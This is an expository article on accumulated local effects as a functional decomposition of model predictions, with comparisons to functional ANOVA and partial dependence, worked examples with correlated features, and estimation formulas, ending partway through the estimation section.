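# Accumulated local effects as a functional decomposition, and the properties a decomposition needs to isolate interactions

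## What does it mean to split a prediction into main effects and interactions?

A functional decomposition writes a function as a sum of simpler functions, each depending on only some of the variables. Statisticians have used such sums since the 1940s, chiefly to divide the variance of a quantity among its sources. In machine learning, they help explain fitted models that are too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Accumulated local effects (ALE), from Apley and Zhu's *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), is a decomposition of this kind, built from small local changes in a model's predictions. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024) argue in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* that any decomposition meant to isolate interactions must have the good properties of ALE.

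The function to decompose is the prediction function $f$: the fitted model, seen simply as a rule that turns $d$ input numbers, the features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, into one predicted number. In a model of bicycle rentals the features might be the hour of the day and the weather, and $f$ the predicted number of rentals in that hour. With two features a decomposition has four components:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=f_\emptyset+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

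Here $f_\emptyset$ is a constant. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are main effects, one for the hour and one for the weather. The last component, $f_{12}$, is an interaction. It holds whatever depends on the two features jointly, for instance that rain costs more rentals at rush hour than at midnight. A third feature brings the count to eight:

$$f=f_\emptyset+f_1+f_2+f_3+f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{23}+f_{123}.$$

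In general, let $D=\{1,\dots,d\}$ be the set of feature indices and let $x_J$ stand for the features whose indices lie in a subset $J$ of $D$. Then

$$f(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq D} f_J(x_J),$$

with one component for every subset, $2^d$ in all. The order of a component is the number of features in it, so main effects have order one and interactions have order two or more. Ten features already give 1,024 components, of which people usually look at the 10 main effects and perhaps a few of the 45 pairs.

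### The split is not unique

Nothing so far fixes what the components are. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, which looks like an interaction and nothing else. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$x_1x_2=(x_1-a)(x_2-b)+b\,x_1+a\,x_2-ab.$$

When $a=b=0$ there are no main effects, but when $a=b=10$ each feature has a steep one. The predictions are the same in both cases because the two sides of the equation are the same function. Changing $a$ and $b$ only changes how that function is divided into main effects and an interaction.

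*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to show how much the split between main effects and interactions can change. The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ seems to contain two main effects and an interaction, but it also equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, which has no separate main effects. Requiring every component to average zero does not make the split unique, because subtracting a constant from the product can center it for any $a$ and $b$.

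Their other example uses two yes/no features, coded 0 and 1. AND is 1 only when both features are 1, and OR is 1 when at least one of them is. If all four combinations are equally likely, AND and OR have the same interaction up to sign, although their tables of values look different. Taking out the averages splits AND into a constant of 0.25, a main effect of $\pm0.25$ for each feature, and a remainder that is $+0.25$ when the features agree and $-0.25$ when they differ. OR has a constant of 0.75, the same main effects, and the same remainder with its sign reversed. In both cases the interaction is a multiple of XOR, the function that indicates whether the two features differ.

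A decomposition needs a rule for what goes into each component, because requiring only that the components add up to $f$ barely constrains them. As Iwasawa and Matsumori point out, one can choose all the lower-order components at random and then define the highest one, $f_D$, as $f$ minus the rest. The components then have the correct sum but are worthless. For example, this could assign a main effect of $2x_1$ to a model that ignores $x_1$, with $-2x_1$ included in the top interaction to cancel it.

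### Functional ANOVA for independent features

The classical rule is to average, subtract and repeat. It goes by the name functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance, and in its classical form it assumes that the features are statistically independent. Write capital $X$ for the features as random quantities. The constant is the overall average, $f_\emptyset=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. For the main effect of $x_1$, hold $x_1$ fixed, average $f$ over all the other features, and subtract the constant. For a pair, hold both features fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two main effects. For any $J$,

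$$f_J(x_J)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_J=x_J]-\sum_{J'\subset J}f_{J'}(x_{J'}),$$

where $J'\subset J$ means a subset smaller than $J$ itself.

Teaching slides from LMU Munich, *Theory of Standard fANOVA*, work through the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2+x_1^2-x_2^2+x_1x_2,$$

with each feature taking the whole numbers from $-10$ to $10$ equally often. A feature then has mean 0, and its square has mean 36.67. The two squares cancel in the overall average, which leaves $f_\emptyset=2$. Holding $x_1$ fixed and averaging over $x_2$ gives $2+x_1^2-36.67$, because the product term averages to zero, so $f_1(x_1)=x_1^2-36.67$. In the same way $f_2(x_2)=36.67-x_2^2$. What remains is $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. At the point $(5,10)$ the prediction is $-23$, and it splits as

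$$-23=2-11.67-63.33+50.$$

Now keep the function and change only the range, so that both features run from 0 to 10. Their mean is 5 and the mean of their squares is 35. The same steps give $f_\emptyset=27$, an interaction of $(x_1-5)(x_2-5)$, and main effects that have each picked up a linear piece, $5(x_1-5)$ and $5(x_2-5)$. At $(5,10)$ the split is now

$$-23=27-10-40+0.$$

The interaction at that point has dropped from 50 to 0, although the model has not changed. Functional ANOVA sets $a$ and $b$ in the identity for $x_1x_2$ to the means of the two features, and those means have changed. Lengerich and colleagues conclude more generally that effects are meaningful only together with a distribution of the data. A statement like "these two features interact strongly" therefore describes both $f$ and the distribution of the features.

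The rule is attractive because every component other than the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features. Sobol′ (2001) uses this property to define the decomposition for features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. For a pair, we can check the property by holding $x_2$ fixed and averaging $f_{12}$ over $X_1$. Because the features are independent, $f$ averages to $f_\emptyset+f_2(x_2)$. The main effect $f_1$ averages to zero, so subtracting $f_\emptyset$ and $f_2(x_2)$ leaves zero.

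The components are therefore uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$. In the example on the range from $-10$ to $10$, each main effect has a variance of about 1,068 and the interaction about 1,344, which makes the interaction 39 percent of the total. The decomposition is also unique. Averaging $f$ over every feature outside $J$ removes all components that involve any of those features and leaves the sum of the components that involve only features in $J$. One can therefore start with the constant and determine each component in turn, moving to larger sets of features. According to LMU Munich, the zero averages and the averaging procedure are equivalent descriptions of one decomposition, provided the features are independent.

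One can also remove a feature from a function by fixing it at a reference value instead of averaging over it. For $x_1x_2$ with the reference point $(a,b)$, this gives the interaction $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$, so every choice of $a$ and $b$ in the identity corresponds to a reference point. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give formulas for a large family of such rules. They start from one projection for each feature, meaning an operation that has no further effect when repeated, and require only that the order of the projections makes no difference. Functional ANOVA is therefore one member of this family, even when the features are independent.

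### Two ways to average when features are dependent

Real features are seldom independent. Temperature goes with the month, and income goes with education. "Hold $x_1$ fixed and average over the others" then has two meanings, which independence had kept equal. Either the others keep the distribution they have in the data as a whole, or they take the distribution they have in cases where $X_1$ really equals $x_1$. Writing $X_{\setminus J}$ for the features outside $J$, the two averages are

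$$\mathrm{PD}_J(x_J)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_J,X_{\setminus J})],\qquad M_J(x_J)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_J=x_J].$$

The function $\mathrm{PD}_J$ is the partial dependence (PD) of $f$ on the features in $J$, a quantity the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To estimate $\mathrm{PD}_1$ at $x_1=0.3$, one sets $x_1$ to 0.3 in every row of the data, leaves the other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. A plot of $M_J$ is a marginal plot, or M plot. The estimate of $M_1$ at $x_1=0.3$ uses only the rows in which $x_1$ is already near 0.3. Neither function is yet a component, since $\mathrm{PD}_{12}$, for example, contains the main effects of both features as well as their interaction.

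Apley and Zhu show the fault of each with a small example. They draw 200 points along the line $x_2=x_1$, add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates, and let the response be $x_1+x_2^2$. This response has no interaction, so a good method should return a straight line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$.

The M plot fails even if the model is perfect. It gives

$$M_1(x_1)=x_1+\mathbb{E}[X_2^2\mid X_1=x_1]\approx x_1+x_1^2,$$

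because $x_2$ travels along with $x_1$. Between 0.3 and 0.8 this curve rises from about 0.39 to 1.44, roughly twice the 0.5 that $x_1$ itself contributes. The M plot for $x_2$ is approximately $x_2+x_2^2$, the same curve again, so the two plots together cannot show which feature enters linearly and which as a square. Regression has a familiar counterpart in omitted-variable bias, where a variable left out of the equation distorts the coefficient of one that stays in.

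For a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with normally distributed features, the size of the distortion is known exactly. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give a formula by which the conditional average has the slope

$$\beta_1+\beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)}.$$

When $\beta_1=0$, the M plot for $x_1$ still slopes even though the model ignores $x_1$. The plot accurately describes what the model tends to predict for cases with a given $x_1$, but it is wrong about how $f$ uses $x_1$, and a larger sample will not correct this.

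Partial dependence does better in theory. Applied to the formula $x_1+x_2^2$, it gives $x_1+\mathbb{E}[X_2^2]$, a straight line with the right slope, shifted by a constant. In practice, though, it is applied to a fitted model, and overwriting $x_1$ with 0.3 in a row where $x_2$ is 0.8 means evaluating that model at $(0.3,\,0.8)$. The two features typically differ by about 0.07 in these data, but here they differ by 0.5. No training point is near, so the prediction there is extrapolation and depends more on the fitting procedure than on the data.

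Apley and Zhu fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, close to the best size by cross-validation. The tree's predictions were far too high in the empty corner where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large, which raised the partial dependence on $x_1$ well above the true line around $x_1=0.2$. Its errors in the opposite corner made the partial dependence on $x_2$ too low at small $x_2$.

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal in every row, $x_1+x_2^2$ and $x_2+x_1^2$ would fit the data equally well, and a fitting procedure might return either. The partial dependence on $x_1$ would be a straight line for the first model and a parabola for the second. Each plot would describe its model correctly, so the seriousness of the extrapolation problem depends on the purpose. Someone auditing the model as software may want to know what it does at $(0.3,\,0.8)$, but someone trying to learn about the process behind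 the data gets an answer that the data do not support. Like the M plot, ALE averages conditionally, which avoids this extrapolation, but it averages local changes in $f$ instead of $f$ itself, which avoids the M plot's mixing.

Partial dependence can also determine the decomposition. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* chooses the components so that a feature's partial dependence equals its main effect plus the constant. This determines what counts as a main effect and what counts as an interaction, but it doesn't remove the extrapolation, because partial dependence still averages predictions over combinations of feature values that may never occur.

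### Methods as operators

Comparing such rules takes a notation for the rule itself, apart from any particular model. Iwasawa and Matsumori treat a decomposition method as a collection of operators $\mathcal{H}_J$, one for each subset $J$ of $D$. The operator $\mathcal{H}_J$ takes any function $g$ of the $d$ features and returns a function of $x_J$ alone, the component of $g$ for $J$. For the prediction function, $f_J=\mathcal{H}_J(f)$. In classical functional ANOVA the first two operators are

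$$\mathcal{H}_\emptyset(g)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)],\qquad \mathcal{H}_1(g)(x_1)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)\mid X_1=x_1]-\mathbb{E}[g(X)].$$

The operators are linear, so we can decompose a sum of functions by decomposing each function and adding the corresponding components. For example, if a model averages the outputs of fifty trees, we can decompose each tree and average the components.

Most methods compute $\mathcal{H}_J$ in two stages. They first compute a raw effect $\mathcal{L}_J(g)$, such as the partial dependence or the conditional average, which still contains lower-order effects. Then they subtract those effects. Methods can differ in either stage.

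A method can also be applied to its own output. A component $f_J$ depends only on the features in $J$, but it can be treated as a function of all $d$ features, so we can apply a second operator to it and write the result as $\mathcal{H}_{J'}\circ\mathcal{H}_J(f)$. In the worked example with features from $-10$ to $10$, the interaction was $x_1x_2$. Applying $\mathcal{H}_1$ to it gives zero, so it contains no main effect of $x_1$. On the range from 0 to 10, reading the interaction directly from the formula would again give $x_1x_2$, but there $\mathcal{H}_1(x_1x_2)=5(x_1-5)$, so the supposed interaction still contains a main effect of $x_1$.

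## How are accumulated local effects defined at each order?

In ALE, the raw effect $\mathcal{L}_J(f)$ adds up averaged changes in the prediction as the features in $J$ increase. Subtracting its lower-order effects gives the component $\mathcal{H}_J(f)$. For a main effect, where $J$ contains a single feature, the only lower-order effect is a constant.

### The main effect of one feature

Suppose for now that $f$ is differentiable. *RHALE* (2023), which develops a variant of ALE, divides the calculation into three steps. The first is to take the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the prediction changes when $x_j$ alone changes. Apley and Zhu call this the local effect of $x_j$. It usually differs from case to case, so the second step averages it over the cases that share a value $z_j$ of the feature. Call this average $s_j(z_j)$. The third step accumulates the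 averages by integrating them from the smallest value of the feature, $x_{\min,j}$, up to $x_j$:

$$s_j(z_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[\partial f(X)/\partial x_j\,\big|\,X_j=z_j\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_j(f)(x_j)=\int_{x_{\min,j}}^{x_j}s_j(z_j)\,dz_j.$$

Subtracting the mean of this curve gives the main effect:

$$\mathcal{H}_j(f)(x_j)=\mathcal{L}_j(f)(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_j(f)(X_j)\big].$$

The starting point of the integral does not affect the centered curve, because changing it only shifts the curve up or down by a constant, which centering removes.

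Take the response $x_1+x_2^2$ again, with the two features nearly equal in every case. The local effect of $x_1$ is 1 everywhere, so its average is 1 at every $z_1$. Integrating gives $x_1-x_{\min,1}$, and centering gives the main effect $x_1-\mathbb{E}[X_1]$. The local effect of $x_2$ is $2x_2$, which integrates to $x_2^2$ plus a constant. The main effects are therefore the correct straight line and parabola, unaffected by the correlation between the features.

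### Why differencing removes the effect of correlated features

ALE and the M plot average over the same cases, those with a given value of $x_1$, yet only the M plot mixes in the effect of $x_2$. A function that Apley and Zhu use in an appendix shows where the two part ways. For the first feature it is

$$h(u,z)=\mathbb{E}[f(u,X_{\setminus 1})\mid X_1=z].$$

Here $z$ selects the cases, and $u$ is the value of $x_1$ that we enter into the model for them. Partial dependence at $u$ is the average of $h(u,z)$ over all $z$. The M plot is $h(x_1,x_1)$. When $x_1$ increases, both arguments of $h$ move together, and the slope of the M plot has two parts:

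$$\frac{d}{dx_1}M_1(x_1)=\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}(x_1,x_1)+\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}(x_1,x_1).$$

The $\partial h/\partial u$ term is the change in the prediction when we alter $x_1$ and keep the same cases. The $\partial h/\partial z$ term comes from switching to cases whose other features differ. ALE accumulates only the $\partial h/\partial u$ term.

In the example, $h(u,z)\approx u+z^2$, so the slope of the M plot is about $1+2x_1$, and the slope of the ALE curve is 1. For a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, the ALE slope for $x_1$ is $\beta_1$ regardless of the correlation between the features, so a feature that the model does not use has a flat curve.

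Apley and Zhu compare this to paired differences in experiments. When a trial measures each patient before and after treatment, age differences between groups can't distort the result, because each patient serves as their own control. Similarly, changing $x_1$ from 0.30 to 0.31 in a case with $x_2=0.33$ changes the prediction by $(0.31+0.33^2)-(0.30+0.33^2)=0.01$, because the $x_2$ term cancels. The change in $x_1$ is also small enough to keep the case close to the data, so the main effect avoids the extrapolation in partial dependence.

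The cancellation removes every component of $f$ that does not involve $x_1$, but it leaves interactions with $x_1$. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the function $x_1^3+x_2+0.5x_1x_2$, whose local effect for $x_1$ is $3x_1^2+0.5x_2$. The term $x_2$ is gone, and cases with the same $x_1$ differ only in $0.5x_2$, which comes from the interaction. The paper shows that, in general, a feature's local effects at a fixed value of that feature can differ between cases only because of interactions with it. If there are none, the second step averages identical numbers, so the choice of distribution to average over does not affect the result.

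Dependence between features does affect an ALE main effect when the function contains an interaction. If the two features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, then $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=\rho x_1$. The average local effect is $3x_1^2+0.5\rho x_1$, and the ALE main effect is $x_1^3+\rho(x_1^2-1)/4$.

An ALE curve joins many small changes, each measured on the cases found at the corresponding value of $x_1$. Apley and Zhu also warn that a rise of 0.5 in the curve between 0.3 and 0.8 does not mean the outcome would rise by 0.5 in a case where $x_1$ moved from 0.3 to 0.8 while $x_2$ stayed fixed, since no such case exists in their data.

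### The interaction of two features

For a pair of features, the local effect is the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_j\partial x_l$. It measures how the slope in $x_j$ changes as $x_l$ changes, and it is zero for any function that is a sum of a part without $x_j$ and a part without $x_l$. ALE averages it over the cases with given values of both features, which gives $s_{jl}(z_j,z_l)$, and integrates twice, starting from the smallest values of the two features, $a$ for $x_j$ and $b$ for $x_l$:

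$$s_{jl}(z_j,z_l)=\mathbb{E}\big[\partial^2 f(X)/\partial x_j\partial x_l\,\big|\,X_j=z_j,\,X_l=z_l\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{jl}(f)(x_j,x_l)=\int_b^{x_l}\!\int_a^{x_j}s_{jl}(z_j,z_l)\,dz_j\,dz_l.$$

This raw effect is not yet a pure interaction. If $f$ has only two features, there is nothing left to average over, and the double integral works out exactly as

$$\mathcal{L}_{12}(f)(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,x_2)-f(a,x_2)-f(x_1,b)+f(a,b).$$

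The function is zero along the two edges $x_1=a$ and $x_2=b$ and depends on where those edges lie. For $f=x_1x_2$, it equals $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$, the same interaction that fixing features at a reference point gives.

To remove this arbitrary element, ALE treats $\mathcal{L}_{jl}(f)$ as a function in its own right. It computes the ALE main effects of that function for $x_j$ and for $x_l$, subtracts both, and then subtracts the mean of what is left:

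$$\mathcal{H}_{jl}(f)=(I-\mathbb{E})\circ(I-\mathcal{L}_j-\mathcal{L}_l)\circ\mathcal{L}_{jl}(f),$$

where $I$ leaves a function unchanged and $\mathbb{E}$ replaces it by its mean. The main effects subtracted here belong to the raw second-order effect. Those of $f$ itself disappeared when we took the mixed derivative. The result has mean zero and no ALE main effect for either feature, which is why Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe it as a "pure interaction effect".

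The protection against extrapolation is weaker for pairs than for single features, because the double integral runs over a whole rectangle, from the corner $(a,b)$ to the point $(x_1,x_2)$. If the two features are nearly equal in every case, most of that rectangle contains no data. The two-feature formula includes $f(a,x_2)$, for example, which is the prediction for a case with the lowest possible $x_1$ and an arbitrary $x_2$. Apley and Zhu assume that every combination of the two features has positive density when they prove that the estimate for a pair converges to the right function.

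### Worked example: the product of two correlated features

Apley and Zhu state the ALE components of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ for standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. To derive them, we start the integrals at arbitrary numbers $a$ and $b$, because normal features have no smallest value.

The constant is the mean of the product, $f_\emptyset=\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=\rho$.

The local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its average among cases with $X_1=z_1$ is $\rho z_1$. Integrating from $a$ to $x_1$ gives $\rho(x_1^2-a^2)/2$. The mean of $X_1^2$ is 1, so centering leaves

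$$f_1(x_1)=\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1),\qquad\text{and by symmetry}\qquad f_2(x_2)=\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-1).$$

For the interaction, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the raw effect is $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$. The derivative of this function with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2-b$, whose average at $X_1=z_1$ is $\rho z_1-b$. Its accumulated effects in $x_1$ and in $x_2$ are therefore

$$\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-a^2)-b(x_1-a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-b^2)-a(x_2-b).$$

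Subtracting both from $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$ cancels the linear terms in $x_1$ and $x_2$. What remains is $x_1x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ plus a constant that depends on $a$ and $b$. The part without that constant has mean $\rho-\rho=0$, so the final centering removes exactly the constant:

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ appears in the answer. Adding up the four components, the squares cancel, the two main effects contribute $-\rho$, and the constant contributes $+\rho$, which leaves $x_1x_2$. For $\rho=0.8$ the split at three points is:

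| $(x_1,x_2)$ | Constant | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| $(2,-2)$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −7.2 | −4 |

The main effects of the product $x_1x_2$ are U-shaped because the local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which tends to be positive when $x_1$ is positive and negative when $x_1$ is negative. The average slope therefore changes sign, as a parabola's does. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the two features are almost equal, so their product is almost $x_1^2$. ALE divides that square equally between the two main effects, and the interaction approaches $-(x_1-x_2)^2/2$, which is close to zero for all of the data. The interaction's standard deviation is $1-\rho^2$, so it falls from 1 for independent features to 0.36 at $\rho=0.8$.

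Partial dependence gives flat main effects for the same function. Apley and Zhu doubt that main effects mean much when features are dependent and interact strongly. They call the choice between the two results largely academic, because nobody should interpret the lower-order effects alone in such a case. This is reasonable for a function of two features, which one can plot in full, but less so for a model with ten features, where people may look only at the main effects.

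### How to read an interaction without its main effects

With two features, we can differentiate the decomposition to see what the interaction component measures. Since $f_{12}=f-f_\emptyset-f_1-f_2$, its slope in $x_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_{12}}{\partial x_1}(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x_1,x_2)-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X)\,\Big|\,X_1=x_1\right].$$

This slope is the local effect of $x_1$ in one case, minus the average local effect among all cases with the same $x_1$. A positive slope means that increasing $x_1$ raises the prediction more, or lowers it less, than it usually does at that value of $x_1$. In the product example, the slope is $x_2-\rho x_1$, the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds its expected value given $x_1$.

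Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network to 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and plotted the ALE interaction between the hour of the day and the weather. When the two main effects are added to the interaction, worse weather reduces rentals at every hour, but less than average around midnight and more than average at rush hour. The interaction component therefore increases around midnight as the weather gets worse, which, read by itself, would wrongly suggest that people like to cycle in the rain at night. The interaction ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide a range as the main effect of the weather, so leaving it out would seriously misstate the weather's effect at busy times.

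Both plots are useful because the component alone shows how large the interaction is, and the sum $f_\emptyset+f_j+f_l+f_{jl}$ shows which way the prediction moves. Zhu and Apley describe this sum as a second-order approximation of the joint effect.

Removing the main effects makes the slope of the interaction $f_{12}$ in $x_1$ average to zero at each value of $x_1$. The interaction itself need not average to zero there, although it does in classical functional ANOVA. In the product example, the average of $f_{12}$ among cases with a given $x_1$ is $\rho(1-\rho^2)(x_1^2-1)/2$, which is about 0.43 for $\rho=0.8$ and $x_1=2$.

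Heiß and colleagues object that second-order ALE plots are hard to interpret and that users must know beforehand which pairs to plot. They instead use the local effects before averaging. They divide the range of $x_j$ into intervals and, within each, fit the local effects as a sum of smooth curves, one for each other feature. A curve that is not flat indicates an interaction, and its shape shows how the other feature changes the effect of $x_j$. They report that the method works less well with strongly correlated features or with interactions among three or more features.

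### Any number of features

The definition extends to any non-empty set $J$ by taking one derivative for each feature in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_J(g)(x_J)=\int_{x_{\min,J}}^{x_J}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^{|J|}g}{\partial x_J}(X)\,\Big|\,X_J=z_J\right]dz_J,$$

where $|J|$ is the number of features in $J$ and the integral runs over each of them. For the empty set, $\mathcal{L}_\emptyset(g)=\mathcal{H}_\emptyset(g)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$.

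There are two recipes for the subtraction. Apley and Zhu go down one order at a time. For three features out of a larger number,

$$\mathcal{H}_{123}=(I-\mathcal{L}_\emptyset)\circ(I-\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2-\mathcal{L}_3)\circ(I-\mathcal{L}_{12}-\mathcal{L}_{13}-\mathcal{L}_{23})\circ\mathcal{L}_{123}.$$

Reading from right to left, one computes the raw third-order effect, subtracts its raw pair effects, subtracts the raw single-feature effects of the result, and then subtracts the mean. The component for the full set $D$ is instead defined as the remainder, $\mathcal{H}_D(f)=f-\sum_{J\subset D}\mathcal{H}_J(f)$.

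Iwasawa and Matsumori replace both rules with one recursion, which holds for every non-empty $J$, including $D$:

$$\mathcal{H}_J=\Big(I-\sum_{J'\subset J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}\Big)\circ\mathcal{L}_J.$$

It subtracts the finished lower-order components of $\mathcal{L}_J(f)$ all at once. They prefer this version because it is simpler and does not use a separate rule for the last component to make the components add up to $f$.

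The two recipes give the same components. Multiplying out the product for three features produces terms such as $\mathcal{L}_3\circ\mathcal{L}_{12}$. These vanish because $\mathcal{L}_{12}$ returns a function that does not depend on $x_3$, so its derivative in $x_3$ is zero. The remaining terms group into $\mathcal{H}_{12}$, $\mathcal{H}_{13}$ and so on, which gives the recursion.

For the full set of features, the raw effect $\mathcal{L}_D(f)$ differs from $f$ only by functions of fewer than $d$ features, such as $f(a,x_2)$ when $d=2$. A lemma of Iwasawa and Matsumori implies that the lower-order ALE components of any such difference add up to the difference itself. Subtracting the lower-order components therefore removes the difference, so we get the same result whether we start from $f$ or from $\mathcal{L}_D(f)$. This means the leftover term in ALE equals the component that the general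 rule would have produced. The decomposition theorem depends partly on this agreement.

As an example of a third-order effect, multiply the earlier product by a third standard normal feature that is independent of the other two, so that $f=x_1x_2x_3$. Starting the integrals at zero, the raw effect is $x_1x_2x_3$ itself. Its raw pair effects are 0 for the first two features, $\rho x_1^2x_3/2$ for the first and third, and $\rho x_2^2x_3/2$ for the second and third. After subtracting them, the single-feature effects and the mean are all zero, so

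$$f_{123}=x_3\Big(x_1x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)\Big).$$

The other non-zero components are $f_3=\rho x_3$, $f_{13}=\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1)x_3$ and $f_{23}=\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_2^2-1)x_3$. Each is $x_3$ times a component of $x_1x_2$, and all the non-zero components add up to $f$.

Few people will plot a third-order effect, but an analyst may want to know whether it can be ignored. Zhu and Apley suggest subtracting the constant, all main effects and all pair interactions from $f$, and comparing the variance of the remainder with that of $f$. In this example the remainder is $f_{123}$, and its share of the variance is $(1-\rho^2)^2/(1+2\rho^2)$. This share is 100 percent when the features are independent and about 6 percent when $\rho=0.8$, although the formula for $f$ is the same.

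### Models without derivatives

A decision tree predicts the same number throughout each of its regions and jumps at the borders. Its derivative is zero inside the regions and does not exist at the jumps, so the integrals above would give zero everywhere. Apley and Zhu therefore define ALE more generally with finite differences. Divide the range of $x_j$ into $K$ intervals with endpoints $z_0<z_1<\dots<z_K$. In each interval, take the cases that fall into it, and average the change in their predictions when $x_j$ goes from the left endpoint to the right one. Then add up the averages as far as $x_j$, and let the width of the widest interval shrink to zero:

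$$\mathcal{L}_j(f)(x_j)=\lim_{K\to\infty}\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_j)}\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_k,X_{\setminus j})-f(z_{k-1},X_{\setminus j})\,\big|\,X_j\in(z_{k-1},z_k]\big],$$

where $k(x_j)$ is the number of the interval that contains $x_j$. For pairs, the cells of a grid replace the intervals, and a difference of differences across the four corners of each cell replaces the mixed derivative. Larger sets of features take one more difference for each feature. If $f$ is smooth enough and the limits exist, the sums for one and two features converge to the integrals given earlier.

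Suppose a small tree predicts 0 when $x_1$ is below 0.5. When $x_1$ is at least 0.5, it predicts 1 if $x_2$ is below 0.8 and 3 otherwise. Both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are nearly equal in every case. The ALE curve for $x_1$ jumps by 1 at 0.5, because practically no case near that point has $x_2$ above 0.8. The partial dependence curve would jump by $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$, because it averages over all cases, and a fifth of them have $x_2$ above 0.8. The ALE curve for $x_2$ jumps by 2 at 0.8. The two ALE jumps match the predictions for the observed cases, which go from 0 to 1 to 3 as the two features rise together.

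The limit need not exist for every model and every distribution. Apley and Zhu prove that it exists for a main effect, and does not depend on how one chooses the intervals, under conditions on the function $h(u,z)$ introduced above:

- The prediction function $f$ is bounded.
- Where $u=z$, $h$ is differentiable in $u$ except at finitely many points, and uniformly so.
- At those exceptional points, $h$ may jump as $u$ increases, but it has a limit from the left and is continuous from the right.
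- Where $u=z$, $h$ is continuous in $z$, again uniformly.

The main effect before centering is then the integral of $\partial h/\partial u$ along $u=z$, plus the sum of all jumps up to $x_j$. Apart from boundedness, the conditions apply to $h$, which is an average over the other features, so $f$ can be much rougher. A model that predicts 1 when $x_1>x_2$ and 0 otherwise has a jump for every value of $x_1$, but averaging over a smooth distribution of $x_2$ turns these jumps into a smooth curve.

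Continuity in $z$ means, roughly, that cases with almost the same $x_j$ have almost the same distribution of the other features. This fails if, for example, $x_2$ is 0 when $x_1$ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts $x_2$ when $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The interval around 0.5 then contains both cases with $x_2=0$ and cases with $x_2=1$. The ALE curve jumps there by the share of cases in the interval with $x_1\ge0.5$, which depends on where the endpoints fall, however narrow the interval is.

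The theorem covers only main effects. For pairs, Apley and Zhu assume the limit exists and give no conditions that guarantee it.

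## How are accumulated local effects estimated, and how accurate are they?

ALE effects are defined as limits over ever narrower bins, with exact averages over the distribution of the features. A data set is finite, so an estimate uses a finite number of bins and averages over the cases in each.

### One feature

Apley and Zhu place the edges of the $K$ bins at quantiles of $x_j$, so that each bin holds about $n/K$ of the $n$ cases. Every case needs two predictions, one with $x_j$ moved to the right edge of its bin and one with $x_j$ moved to the left edge. The other features keep their values. The estimator averages the differences within each bin and adds up the averages from left to right:

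$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_j(f)(x_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_j)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{bin }k}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,\setminus j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,\setminus j})\big],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in bin $k$. Subtracting the mean of this curve over the $n$ cases gives the estimated main effect.

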